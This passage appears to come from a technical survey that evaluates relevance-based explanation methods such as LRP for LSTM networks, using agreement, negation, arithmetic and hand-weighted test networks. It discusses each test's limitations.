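LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text. It fits a linear model to the network's outputs on 3,000 random extracts of one to six words. Cell decomposition, a forerunner of CD, calculates how much of the cell state at each step remains after the later forget gates, and assigns each word the increase from the previous step.

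LRP-all is within five points of the best method in every column. Only DeepLIFT matches this, but Poerner and colleagues had adapted it to treat gates as LRP-all does, so its similar scores are not independent support. Each of the other methods scores poorly in at least one column. Occluding single words barely beats choosing a random word on Yelp, probably because a review sentence often contains several words with the same message. Masking seven words at a time solves that problem but makes occlusion much worse at finding the subject. LIMSSE finds the subject about as often as choosing the word before the verb does, because a six-word extract cannot contain both a verb and a distant subject.

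The high percentages are less impressive when compared with the baselines. On Yelp, picking a random word scores 70%, probably because there are only two classes and the network tends to predict the class most of the sentences came from. In the agreement test, the word before the verb is the subject 66% of the time, so LRP-all's 86% is 20 points above always picking that word without using the network.

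Integrated Gradients did better than LRP when Wehner and colleagues predicted lane changes, but here it does worse in all four columns. This fits Wehner and colleagues' suggestion that gradients are more informative in an LSTM with layer normalisation, which these LSTMs lack. Poerner and colleagues had expected Integrated Gradients to work despite saturated tanh functions, but on the forum posts it scored only one point more than Gradient × Input. They suggest that 50 steps along the path may have been too few.

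Cell decomposition follows only the content that stays in the cell state and ignores what travels through the cell output into later cell inputs and gates. It found the top word as often as LRP-all did, so most of the decisive evidence in these LSTMs probably stayed in the cell state, and the test provides little information about how well LRP traces the other routes. The test also examines only one word per text, and Poerner and colleagues did not try the other three product rules.

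### Zeros among handwritten digits

Yang, Tresp and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, built a task in which the rule for the correct answer is known. They arranged between 1 and 32 randomly drawn images of handwritten digits in a sequence, and an LSTM decided whether the sequence contained a zero. They trained the LSTM on 10,000 sequences, tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated the experiment five times. The average accuracy was 97.2%.

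They then applied LRP-all, added up the relevances of the pixels in each image, and compared the sums with vectors that had a 1 at the position of each image of a zero and a 0 everywhere else. This gave an AUROC of 0.987 and an AUPRC of 0.935. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen zero has more relevance than a randomly chosen other digit, so random relevances would score 0.5. The AUPRC measures how few other digits are mixed in with the zeros at the top of the relevance ranking.

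One of the examples from Yang and colleagues has twelve digits, with zeros in the first and tenth places. The third digit, a 6, also received high relevance. If the 6 ranked between the two zeros, 19 of the 20 pairs of a zero and another digit would be in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.95. The AUPRC would fall further, to about 0.83, because one of the top three digits is not a zero. Yang and colleagues call the 6 a mistake, but they also explain that it strongly resembles a zero. The high relevance is correct if the LSTM processed it as a zero.

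These measures treat each digit as either relevant or irrelevant. When a sequence contains two zeros, either is enough for the answer "yes", and the task does not determine how they should share the relevance. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 score as well as two shares of 0.5, provided that every other digit has less than 0.1. The AUROC is also undefined for sequences without zeros, so the result leaves out about 27% of random sequences. These are all the cases in which the correct answer is "no", and every digit in them is part of the evidence.

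Even in this task, the network can also use the length of the sequence as evidence. The chance that a sequence contains a zero rises from 10% for one digit to 97% for 32 digits, and length alone is enough to answer correctly in about 80% of cases. An LSTM could learn to favour "yes" more with each step, and an accurate explanation might then give some relevance to digits that are not zeros. The high AUROC suggests that this effect was small or spread evenly over the digits.

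Yang and colleagues used the experiment to check their implementation before explaining predictions of breast cancer treatment. The experiment shows that this form of LRP can find a clear signal over as many as 32 steps, but it included no other explanation methods, so a simpler one might have done as well.

### Averaged heatmaps of short phrases

In "not good", the negation should count towards a negative prediction and "good" should count against it. Arras and colleagues tested this on the film-review LSTM by constructing hundreds of two- and three-word phrases and averaging the LRP-all relevances of the words in each position. Each word in the table stands for a group of words with similar roles, and the target class is always the one the LSTM predicted.

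| Phrase | Predicted class | Average relevances | Number of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

As expected, the negation supports the negative class, "good" opposes it, and "very" has the same sign as the word it strengthens. The relevance of "very" is smaller than that of the word it strengthens. The standard deviations in the first row are 0.3 and 0.5, so the signs must have been the same in nearly all the phrases. This is better evidence about negation than the individual heatmaps from 2017, which the researchers had picked as examples.

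Arras and colleagues kept only phrases that the network classified as they expected. They began with the 50 words that the LSTM classified most strongly as positive, and with published lists of 39 negations and 69 amplifiers. They kept the modifiers that the LSTM classified as neutral on their own, which left 8 negations and 29 amplifiers. When the 8 negations were combined with the positive words, the LSTM classified 60% of the phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. They then dropped every negation for which the LSTM classified fewer than 40% of the phrases as negative, which left "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". These five form 250 phrases with the 50 positive words. The average covers only the 213 that the LSTM classified as negative, and none of them contains the word "not".

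The filter was stricter for the other phrases. Twelve amplifiers remained for the positive words. The average for "very good" includes 347 of the 600 possible phrases, and that for "not very good" includes about 15% of the possible combinations.

This selection makes sense because an accurate explanation need not give a large positive relevance to a negation that the LSTM ignores. In the phrases that remain, the LSTM classifies the positive word alone as positive, the negation alone as neutral and the two together as negative, so the negation must have changed the classification. This does not mean that "good" should have negative relevance, because the negation may have changed the effect of "good", as "used to be" may have done with "favorite".

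The discarded phrases would have provided a harder test. When Arras and colleagues combined negations with negative words, as in "never bad", the LSTM classified 81% of the phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. They concluded that the LSTM did not detect the negation and left these phrases out. An accurate explanation would have to show that the negation did little to weaken the negative classification, contrary to what a reader would expect. An explanation that only reproduced the rules of English would fail this test, although it would do well on the phrases in the table.

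Arras and colleagues did examine a similar case in a real sentence. The LSTM classified "it never fails to engage us" as very negative, and the heatmap suggested that it had not taken "never" into account. A shorter version supports this reading, since the LSTM also classified "fails to engage us" as very negative. It did recognise the negation in "never engages us", which it classified as negative. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed the negation in the full sentence.

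### Using LRP to study grammar

Poerner and colleagues assume that the LSTM relies on a verb's subject, and use this assumption to judge explanation methods. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) instead relies on LRP-all to find out whether an LSTM matches verbs with their subjects or depends on accidental patterns in its training data.

Gulordava and colleagues trained the network, a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. Hao gave it the beginnings of sentences built from fixed templates, such as "The keys on the table", and compared its scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb. He started LRP from the difference between the two scores, so the relevances explain why the network preferred one form to the other. This avoids the problem with the film-review test, where the explanation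 covered only one class.

The table shows eight of his ten templates. The third column gives the percentage of cases in which the subject had the largest relevance, whether positive or negative. The last column gives the percentage expected if every position in the template were equally likely to have the largest relevance, counting a group such as "in front of" as one position.

| Example (verb last) | Correct predictions | Subject first | Equal chance |
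|---|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100 | 65 | 50 |
| The manager the skater admires | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| The mechanic said the manager laughs | 96 | 55 | 20 |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 | 17 |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 | 20 |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99 | 25 | 25 |
| The senator knows many different foreign languages and is | 81 | 23 | 20 |
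| The officers the parents hate laugh | 57 | 20 | 20 |

The other two templates add "that" to the second and last examples. Across all ten templates, the percentage of correct predictions and the percentage with the subject first correlate at 0.65. Hao concludes that the network predicts the verb correctly to the extent that it can tell the subject from other nouns, and that its success is not a "Clever Hans" effect.

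This correlation is the part of the study that could have counted against LRP, since relevances that were only noise would not be expected to follow the network's accuracy. But it is based on only ten points, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.91. Without the two versions of "The officers the parents hate laugh", where the network does little better than guessing, the published percentages give a correlation of about 0.37. Sentence difficulty could also affect both the network's accuracy and how often the subject ranks first in relevance. The simplest template has the fewest positions, so the subject is more likely to rank first by chance.

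In the rest of the argument, Hao assumes that LRP-all is accurate. He chose LRP partly because Arras and colleagues had found that it did well on simple tasks, and because its relevances are signed and can be summed over groups of words. If LRP-all tended to misplace relevance in complicated sentences, the network could appear to lose track of the subject there. His study and the agreement test of Poerner and colleagues therefore cannot confirm each other, because each relies on an assumption that the other tests.

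The word that decides between two answers may not be the one that contributes most to the winning score. Hao's results for "the" illustrate this difficulty. In "The senators laugh", only the noun indicates number, and the network is always right, so it must use the noun. Yet "The" had the larger relevance in 35% of these cases. This is not necessarily an error in LRP. Suppose that "The" always raises the plural form's lead by 2, "senators" raises it by 1 and "senator" lowers it by 4. The network then predicts plural for "The senators", with a lead of 3, and singular for "The senator", with a lead of −2. It is right both times because of the noun, but in the plural case "The" contributes more to the score than the noun does.

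The relevances of nouns and their determiners also tended to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −0.73. Hao interprets this as the determiner adjusting the strength of the noun. The correlation could also come partly from the epsilon rule, which produces large opposite relevances when the terms of a sum nearly cancel. His data do not separate the two explanations.

### When a miss is a true report

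In all these tests, the network may use evidence that the experimenter did not have in mind. Poerner and colleagues mention a sentence that begins "few if any events in history are". The word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but it is not a noun, so an explanation that ranks it as most relevant gets no credit. Hao found a similar case in "The farmers smile and swim". The network predicts the second verb almost perfectly, although the subject ranks as most relevant no more often than chance. Much of the relevance goes to "smile" and "and", and "smile" is plural, so it reveals the number as well as the subject does.

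A network may also give one of the answers without needing positive evidence for it. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) applies CD to a language model and finds that plural verbs receive most of their support from a plural noun, while singular verbs also receive strong support from words that have no grammatical number. It concludes that singular is the model's default, though this conclusion is only as reliable as CD. In a network with such a default, an accurate explanation of a singular verb would often place the highest relevance outside the subject.

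A default of this kind may partly explain why LRP-all scored only 52% on wrong predictions in the agreement test. If the LSTM lost the information that the subject was plural and defaulted to the singular, there might be no singular noun that caused the error. In other cases, LRP-all may have missed a noun that did cause it. The score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

Hao traced a strange pattern in one of his templates to a bias in the network. In sentences such as "The manager the skater admires", the subject had more relevance than the other noun even when the prediction was wrong. The network was biased towards the verb "like", which fits more contexts than "likes" because it is also a preposition. When Hao left out the sentences that ended in this verb, the pattern disappeared.

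Human annotations can also miss evidence that the network uses. Poerner and colleagues compared explanations with the words that people had marked as relevant in a set of forum posts. In one post on electronics, LRP highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which the annotator had not marked. But 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the collection are in electronics posts, so the network had probably learned to use it.

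Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute scores unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is true only if unexpected evidence lowers every method's score by about the same amount. A grammar program that always picked out the subject would score 100% on correct predictions in the agreement test without using the network at all. A real explanation method that similarly favoured nouns would gain an unfair advantage whenever the LSTM relied on a word like "few".

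A partial remedy is to change the supposed evidence and check whether the prediction changes. If replacing "link" with "links" changes the predicted verb from singular to plural, the network used the subject in that sentence, whatever the explanation shows. Scoring only such sentences would remove many of the doubtful misses, but not those like "The senators laugh", where the network uses the noun but another word may contribute more to the score. To settle those, the experimenter has to know how the network computes its answer, for example by setting its weights by hand.

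## Fidelity tested on addition and subtraction

To measure fidelity, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two of the numbers in a sequence, so that the contribution of every number is known.

### The two tasks

Both tasks adapt the adding problem, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1996 and which is now a standard test of how well recurrent networks retain early inputs. In the original problem, markers indicate which two numbers the network should add. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

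In their version, every step has two channels. A number the network should ignore goes in the first channel, and a number that counts goes in the second. The other channel holds a zero. A short subtraction sequence might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second channel | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected relevance | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

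The correct answer is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the task were addition, the answer would be 1.5 and the expected relevances would be 0.9 and 0.6.

Arras and colleagues placed the two relevant numbers at random positions. For addition, they drew all numbers uniformly from the ranges −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1. For subtraction, they used only the range 0.5 to 1. They excluded numbers closer to zero to make learning easier, because these would push the network towards very large weights. They trained the networks on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, then used longer sequences for validation (2,500 of 11 or 12 steps) and testing (2,500 of 13 or 14 steps).

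Each network is a standard LSTM with a single memory cell, followed by a linear output layer without a bias. The cell input and the three gates each have two weights for the channels, one weight for the previous cell output and one bias, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 parameters. The output layer adds one weight, for a total of 17.

The weights started at random values between −1 and 1, and the biases at zero. The networks were trained for 1,000 steps with the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise the mean squared error. The learning rate started at 0.002 and fell by 5% after ten steps without improvement, and the gradient norm was capped at 5. About half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs reached a validation error below 0.0001. For each task, Arras and colleagues explained 50 of these networks, which also had a test error below 0.0001. Their typical error is therefore less than 0.01,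 while the answers to the subtraction task range from −0.5 to 0.5.

### Three measures of fidelity

Here $n_a$ is the earlier of the two relevant numbers and $n_b$ the later, $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the relevances of their steps, and $y$ is the network's output. Arras and colleagues compute three measures for each of the 50 networks over the 2,500 test sequences, then average them across networks.

The correlation between $R_a$ and $n_a$ should be 1 in both tasks. The correlation between $R_b$ and $n_b$ should be 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction.

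The share is the portion of the absolute relevance that falls on the two relevant steps,

$$\text{share} = \text{average of } \frac{|R_a| + |R_b|}{\sum_t |R_t|},$$

and should be 100%. An explanation that spread its relevance evenly over all 13 or 14 steps would have a share of about 15%.

Only the workshop paper reports the squared gap, which is the average of $(R_a + R_b - y)^2$ and should be zero. If both numbers were given zero relevance, the gap would be about 1.17 on addition and 0.042 on subtraction, which are the average squares of the correct answers.

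The next table shows how four possible explanations would do on subtraction. The third column gives their relevances for 0.9 − 0.6, and the last three give their results over many sequences.

| Explanation | $R_a$ and $R_b$ | For 0.9 − 0.6 | Correlations | Share | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from zero | $n_a$ and $-n_b$ | 0.9 and −0.6 | 1 and −1 | 100% | 0 |
| Measured from the average | $n_a - 0.75$ and $0.75 - n_b$ | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1 and −1 | 100% | 0 |
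| Half the right size | $n_a/2$ and $-n_b/2$ | 0.45 and −0.3 | 1 and −1 | 100% | 0.010 |
| Everything on the first number | $n_a - n_b$ and $0$ | 0.3 and 0 | 0.71 and undefined | 100% | 0 |

The share is perfect in all four cases because it does not depend on how an explanation divides the relevance between the two numbers. The error of scale in the third row shows up only in the gap, and the wrong division in the fourth row shows up only in the correlations.

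None of the measures distinguishes between the explanations in the first two rows. The second explanation measures each number relative to 0.75, the average number in this task. The two averages cancel in a subtraction, so the relevances still add up to the output. But the 0.6 gets a relevance of +0.15 in the second explanation and −0.6 in the first. It is positive in the second because a typical second number would have lowered the answer by more than 0.6. The addition task can't distinguish between the explanations either, because its numbers average zero, which makes the two identical.

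Both explanations are correct, each for a different reference input. In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a network predicted the average global temperature from maps of annual temperatures, and its explanations changed substantially in size and spatial pattern with the reference input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes zero as a reasonable but arbitrary reference, and one that Gradient × Input and LRP can be read as using implicitly. The relevances from LRP-all are therefore probably measured from zero, but the published statistics do not confirm this. Fitting a straight line to $R_b$ against $n_b$ would show which reference applies, since the intercept would be 0 for a reference of zero and 0.75 for the other.

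### Results for addition

The table gives the results for addition, with correlations and shares in percent. Arras and colleagues used no stabiliser for any of the LRP rules.

| Explanation | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Share | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 0.000002 |
| CD | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.92 | 0.00004 |
| Occlusion | 99.990 | 99.990 | 99.82 | 0.0002 |
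| Gradient × Input | 99.960 | 99.954 | 99.68 | 0.0024 |
| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 1.1 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 1.3 |

Four methods are almost perfect, and the differences between them are too small to matter in practice. The other three product rules fail badly. LRP-abs and LRP-prop give the two relevant steps little more than the 15% they would get if relevance were spread evenly over all steps. The squared gaps of all three are close to 1.17, so the relevances of the two numbers account for the output about as poorly as zeros would.

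LRP-prop and LRP-abs probably did badly mainly because they pass relevance to the forget gates, and so to the steps that come after a number. LRP-prop is also unstable without a stabiliser, which put it at a disadvantage, but this cannot be the main cause because LRP-abs does not have this problem and did almost equally badly. The results for LRP-half fit the forget-gate explanation. LRP-half takes away half of the stored content's relevance at every step back, so the later number, which is closer to the end of the sequence, loses less and has a higher correlation.

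### Results for subtraction

Subtraction separates the four methods that had passed.

| Explanation | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Share | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 | 0.0008 |
| Gradient × Input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 | 0.0006 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 | 0.05 |
| CD | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 | 0.05 |
| LRP-half | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 | 0.05 |
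| LRP-abs | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 | 0.04 |
| LRP-prop | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 | 0.04 |

Only LRP-all and Gradient × Input come close to the expected 100, −100 and 100. All the other methods have gaps about as large as the 0.042 that an explanation of all zeros would have. The shares for LRP-abs and LRP-prop are almost exactly what an even spread would produce.

The methods also differ in how much their results vary from one network to the next. For the correlation with $n_a$, the standard deviation over the 50 networks is 3.5 points for LRP-all, 1.6 for Gradient × Input and 39.1 for CD. CD must therefore do much better on some networks than on others, although all 50 subtract accurately. The networks probably do not all compute the answer in the same way.

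### Why subtraction needs the gates

Addition doesn't depend on order, so a network can ignore the order of the sequence. A single cell can multiply every number in the second channel by a small weight and accumulate the results, keeping all its gates constant and its forget gate near 1.

For subtraction, the network has to remember which number came first, and Arras and colleagues point out that it needs its gates for this. They do not describe how the trained networks do it, but it is possible to construct a cell that works. Let the gates respond to the first channel. When it contains a number, the input gate shuts and the forget gate opens, so the cell keeps its state. When it contains zero, the input gate opens and the forget gate shuts, and the cell replaces its state with

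$$0.1 \times (\text{number in the second channel}) - (\text{previous cell output}).$$

The output gate stays open, and the output weight is −10. The values are small enough for the tanh functions to make little difference.

In the sequence at the start of this section, the state is 0 after step 1 and 0.1 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.09 after step 2. It stays at 0.09 until step 5, when it becomes 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.09 = −0.03. Step 6 leaves it unchanged, and the output is −10 × −0.03 = 0.3. The cell distinguishes the two numbers by reversing the sign of the first when the second arrives.

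LRP-all explains this cell correctly. It passes the output of 0.3 back to the state at step 5, where the epsilon rule divides it in proportion to 0.06 and −0.09. The current number receives 0.06/−0.03 × 0.3 = −0.6, and the previous output receives −0.09/−0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is passed back to the number at step 2. The gates receive no relevance, which is correct here because they act only as switches and the signals carry the numbers.

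Small numbers would also make learning harder, because a gate acting as such a switch needs a fairly large weight on the first channel to distinguish 0 from 0.5, and would need one about fifty times as large to distinguish 0 from 0.01.

### Why occlusion and CD fail

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers, so their output becomes unreliable when one is missing. This can explain why the correlation with the second number is only −69.0. But it does not explain why the relevant steps get only 25.4% of the relevance, while the irrelevant steps get about three times as much, because both relevant numbers are still there when occlusion zeroes an irrelevant step.

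Another possible reason is that zeroing a step leaves zeros in both channels, which never happens in the training data. The constructed cell's gates respond to the first channel, so they treat a zeroed irrelevant step as a step with a relevant number, and the stored value changes sign. The table shows this effect on the same sequence.

| Step set to zero | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
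| Output | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Relevance by occlusion | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The two relevant numbers get exactly the right relevances, but they account for only 26% of the total. This is close to the 25.4% for the trained networks, though it does not prove that those networks work the same way. In the addition task, a gate cannot use the first channel like this, because the numbers there lie on both sides of zero and a gate can only move in one direction as its input increases. Occlusion may therefore succeed at addition partly because of the range of the numbers, and not only because order is irrelevant.

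Occlusion correctly measures how the output changes when a step is set to zero. Reading this change as the step's share of the original output is a mistake, and can be a large one when the network was never trained on such a step.

For CD, Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates are the cause. CD has to express each gate as a sum of contributions, which is difficult when the sigmoid is flat. Suppose two inputs each add 10 to a gate's value before the sigmoid. Either alone would open the gate almost completely, so removing one barely changes the gate, but CD still has to divide the open gate between them.

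How CD assigns mixed terms may also contribute. When a chosen number's content is multiplied by a gate that other steps have opened, CD counts the product as part of the surroundings. In the constructed cell, step 6 opens the forget gate that preserves the result of step 5, so the 0.6 would lose its relevance. In the addition cell, the forget gate can stay open because of its bias, so the problem does not arise. This difference would explain why CD fails only at subtraction, but Arras and colleagues do not test either explanation.

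### More cells and positive numbers

LRP-all's good results apply to networks with one memory cell. Arras and colleagues report that the results get worse when the LSTM has more cells, and can also get worse when the addition task is simply restricted to positive numbers. They give no figures for either case, but suggest that the network may then use its gates to store the numbers' values.

LRP-all would misdescribe such a network if the signal came from something other than the relevant number. Suppose that the bias holds the cell input constant and the input gate opens in proportion to the number, so that a number of 0.9 adds 0.9 units to the cell. LRP-all passes the relevance of this product to the cell input, and the epsilon rule passes it on to the bias, so the number receives none. A sigmoid is not exactly proportional to its input, so a trained cell would more likely encode the number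 in both the gate and the signal, and LRP-all would lose part of the relevance. If the cell input came entirely from the number, all of the relevance would still reach the right step.

This account fits both observations. A gate cannot be negative, so a gate that scales a constant signal always adds to the cell with the same sign. One cell can add positive numbers this way, but with signed numbers the cell input has to supply at least the sign. A network with two cells can avoid this restriction, because one cell can respond to positive numbers and the other to negative ones, with opposite weights in the output layer. The original tasks therefore nearly force the network to keep the numbers in its signals, where LRP-all assigns relevance.

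The decline in larger networks may have causes other than the gates, because adding cells also adds recurrent connections, along which relevance could reach the wrong steps. The decline with positive numbers is stronger evidence for the gates' role, because only the range of the numbers changes. One could test this directly by fixing all the gates at their values for one sequence, changing a relevant number and checking whether the output still changes by the right amount. If it did not, the gates would be carrying part of the number.

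Arjona-Medina and colleagues had already warned in *RUDDER* (2018) that a network may use gates that receive no relevance, and that this may lead to inconsistencies. The chapter proposes either changing the LSTM so that its gates cannot store inputs or using a product rule that gives gates some of the relevance.

The decline matters because LSTMs used in practice are much larger. The film-review classifier has roughly 58,000 parameters in its two LSTMs, compared with 17 here. LRP-all's high fidelity has been measured only at the smallest possible size, and the one reported observation about larger networks is unfavourable.

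### Is passing necessary, or sufficient?

Arras and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation method in more complex settings. The chapter is more cautious about the necessity, describing a method that fails with so few parameters as generally less suited.

They are clearly right that passing the test is not sufficient. LRP-all passes with one cell but does worse with several. Gradient × Input also passes, though it was much less selective than LRP-all on the film reviews.

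LRP-all and Gradient × Input both pass, but these are not independent successes. LRP-all without a stabiliser is Gradient × Input with every gate held constant and every tanh replaced by a fixed ratio. In a cell like the constructed one, the gates are saturated and the tanh functions are almost linear, so holding them fixed changes little and the two methods nearly agree. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the same connection in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* to compute LRP for Transformers with a modified form of Gradient × Input. The subtraction task is hard for occlusion and CD, but it does not test the feature that distinguishes LRP-all from Gradient × Input in larger LSTMs.

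Whether a method needs to pass the addition and subtraction tests depends on its use. CD and occlusion fail at subtraction, but in the deletion test on film reviews, which measures selectivity, both found the most relevant words about as well as LRP-all did. The failure at subtraction is therefore little reason to reject CD if the goal is only to find the most influential words, but it is a good reason if the goal is to say that one word counted twice as much as another.

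The requirement also doesn't carry over to other architectures. LRP-half fails both arithmetic tasks, but AttnLRP, a method for Transformers, uses the same equal split for products. According to Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP's developers found that it did better than an earlier version of LRP that treats attention weights the way LRP-all treats gates. *MambaLRP* (2024) also uses an equal split for the gates in Mamba, a newer type of sequence model.

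The difference probably comes from how often the relevance is halved. In Mamba, each block multiplies its result by such a gate once, so the relevance is halved once per block. In an LSTM, LRP-half halves the relevance of stored content at every time step. Mamba also has a component that carries content from step to step, but in that component *MambaLRP* treats one factor of each product as constant, which is closer to LRP-all.

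Strictly requiring a method to pass on every accurate LSTM that adds numbers would also exclude LRP-all, because it does worse on larger networks and on positive numbers. It is more reasonable to treat each failure as a counterexample. CD's result on subtraction proves that the amounts it assigns can be badly wrong on an accurate standard LSTM, so nobody can trust them on another LSTM without some evidence that the other network works differently. The same reasoning applies to LRP-all wherever a network may store evidence in its gates.

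### Later tests with known amounts

Independent repetitions of the arithmetic test are hard to find. Arras and colleagues adapted the reference code *LRP for LSTM* for the experiment, and that code comes with a list of six follow-up studies. The list is not presented as complete, but the only two studies on it that use the arithmetic tasks are by Arras and colleagues.

Other researchers still use such tasks, but to test networks rather than explanations. *MC-LSTM* (2021), which introduces an LSTM that conserves the quantities it stores, uses the adding problem with numbers between 0 and 0.5. It also uses a harder task in which the network receives ten numbers between 1 and 2 at each step. All these numbers are positive, so the tasks would be good for measuring how much LRP-all's results decline under the condition Arras and colleagues identified.

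In their 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues tested explanations of Transformers on real sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. One of their measures is the portion of positive relevance that falls on the subject. This resembles the share in the arithmetic tasks, but there is no known amount that the subject should receive.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared explanations with known amounts, although their network is not an LSTM. They trained an ordinary feed-forward network to predict the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a simple model of chaotic behaviour in the atmosphere. The network uses the current values of three variables to predict their values 0.25 time units later, and it explains 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They then calculated reference explanations from the equations themselves,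 without using the network. They calculated one set for methods that measure sensitivity, another for LRP and Gradient × Input, whose reference input is implicit, and a third for methods whose reference input the user chooses.

They found that these groups of methods answer different questions and do not approximate a single true explanation. The network's explanations could also differ most from the known equations where its forecasts were best. An accurate network may have learned a function that gives the right outputs but responds differently than the equations do to changes in the inputs, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean the explanation method is wrong.

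The same problem could arise with the arithmetic LSTMs. In the subtraction task, a relevant number is always between 0.5 and 1, and training does not determine how the network handles smaller ones. Yet a relevance of 0.9 for the number 0.9 is measured relative to zero. A network could subtract perfectly within the training range but handle a relevant number of zero in some other way, and an accurate explanation might then not give 0.9.

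## Tests on LSTMs whose internal mechanism is known

Even when an LSTM subtracts accurately, how it does so is uncertain, so an explanation that looks odd may be correct. Setting every weight by hand removes this uncertainty. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) did this for four small LSTMs, so he knew what each memory cell did before he explained any prediction. By his standard, all five explanation methods he tried, including LRP with the LRP-all rule, gave wrong results on some of the networks.

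LRP-all went wrong for two unrelated reasons. The first is a numerical problem that occurs when a cell state is exactly zero, which should be rare in trained networks. The second is evidence that acts through gates, a problem that Arras and colleagues also found in an LSTM they had trained.

### Four networks with hand-set weights

Hao uses large weights and biases to open or shut most gates. A gate with a value of 50 before its sigmoid is effectively fully open, and one with a value of −50 is effectively shut. Each input symbol enters the network as a vector with a 1 in the symbol's position and 0 elsewhere.

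The counting network, which decides whether a string contains more a's than b's, has a single cell whose gates are always open. Each a adds 0.46 to the cell state and each b subtracts 0.46, so the state is proportional to the number of a's minus the number of b's. The score for "true" is the tanh of the state, and the score for "false" is a small constant.

Two networks decide whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc as a subsequence, so other letters may stand between the two. For example, "acb" is true and "aaa" is false. The counter-based network has seven cells. Four count the letters, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. After "aaabbc" the seven counts are 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The input gate of the cell that counts b's that complete ab opens only if an a has already occurred.

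The automaton-based network simulates a machine that is always in one of a few states and may change state each time it reads a letter. The network has one cell for every combination of state and latest letter, and only one cell is active at a time. The forget gates are always shut, so the cells keep nothing from one step to the next. The current letter supplies the new content, and the input gates determine which cell receives it based on the previous cell outputs.

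The bracket network reads round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket is due. After "([]", the correct prediction is ")". The network stores the unclosed brackets as a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed, and represents a round bracket as 1 and a square one as −1.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao then states what a correct explanation of each should look like.

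| Network | Expected relevance |
|---|---|
| Counting | Roughly equal in size for all letters, with opposite signs for a and b |
| Subsequence (both networks) | Non-zero only for letters that belong to one of the pairs |
| Brackets | Largest for the last unclosed bracket |

He compared these expectations by eye with explanations from occlusion, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-all. He also ran a deletion test on the two subsequence networks. He didn't test the other three product rules.

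### A worked example

Hao's published weights are simple enough that some explanations can be calculated by hand. When the counter-based network reads "acb", the a raises the count of a's to 0.60, and the c raises a count that does not affect the result. The b then produces a candidate value of 0.60 for the cell that counts completed ab pairs. The a-counting cell outputs 0.54, so the pair-counting cell's input gate is 100 × 0.54 − 50 = 4.0 before the sigmoid and 0.98 after it. The pair-counting cell stores 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59, and the score for "true" is tanh(0.59) = 0.53.

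| Explanation of the score 0.53 | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Occlusion | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 |
| LRP-half | 0.22 | 0 | 0.13 |

LRP-all assigns no relevance to the "a", although the score would fall to zero without it. The "a" affects the result only by opening a gate, and LRP-all assigns no relevance to gates. In every subsequence he examined on this network, Hao found that LRP gave no relevance to the first letter of the pair.

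Hao did not test LRP-half, but the calculation suggests that it would assign relevance to the a. The amount would be unreliable, because LRP-half halves the relevance of the a-count at every forget gate. Each extra letter between the a and the b therefore halves the relevance of the a. Ten more c's there would reduce it to 0.0002 without changing the network's score.

### Where LRP-all fails and where it succeeds

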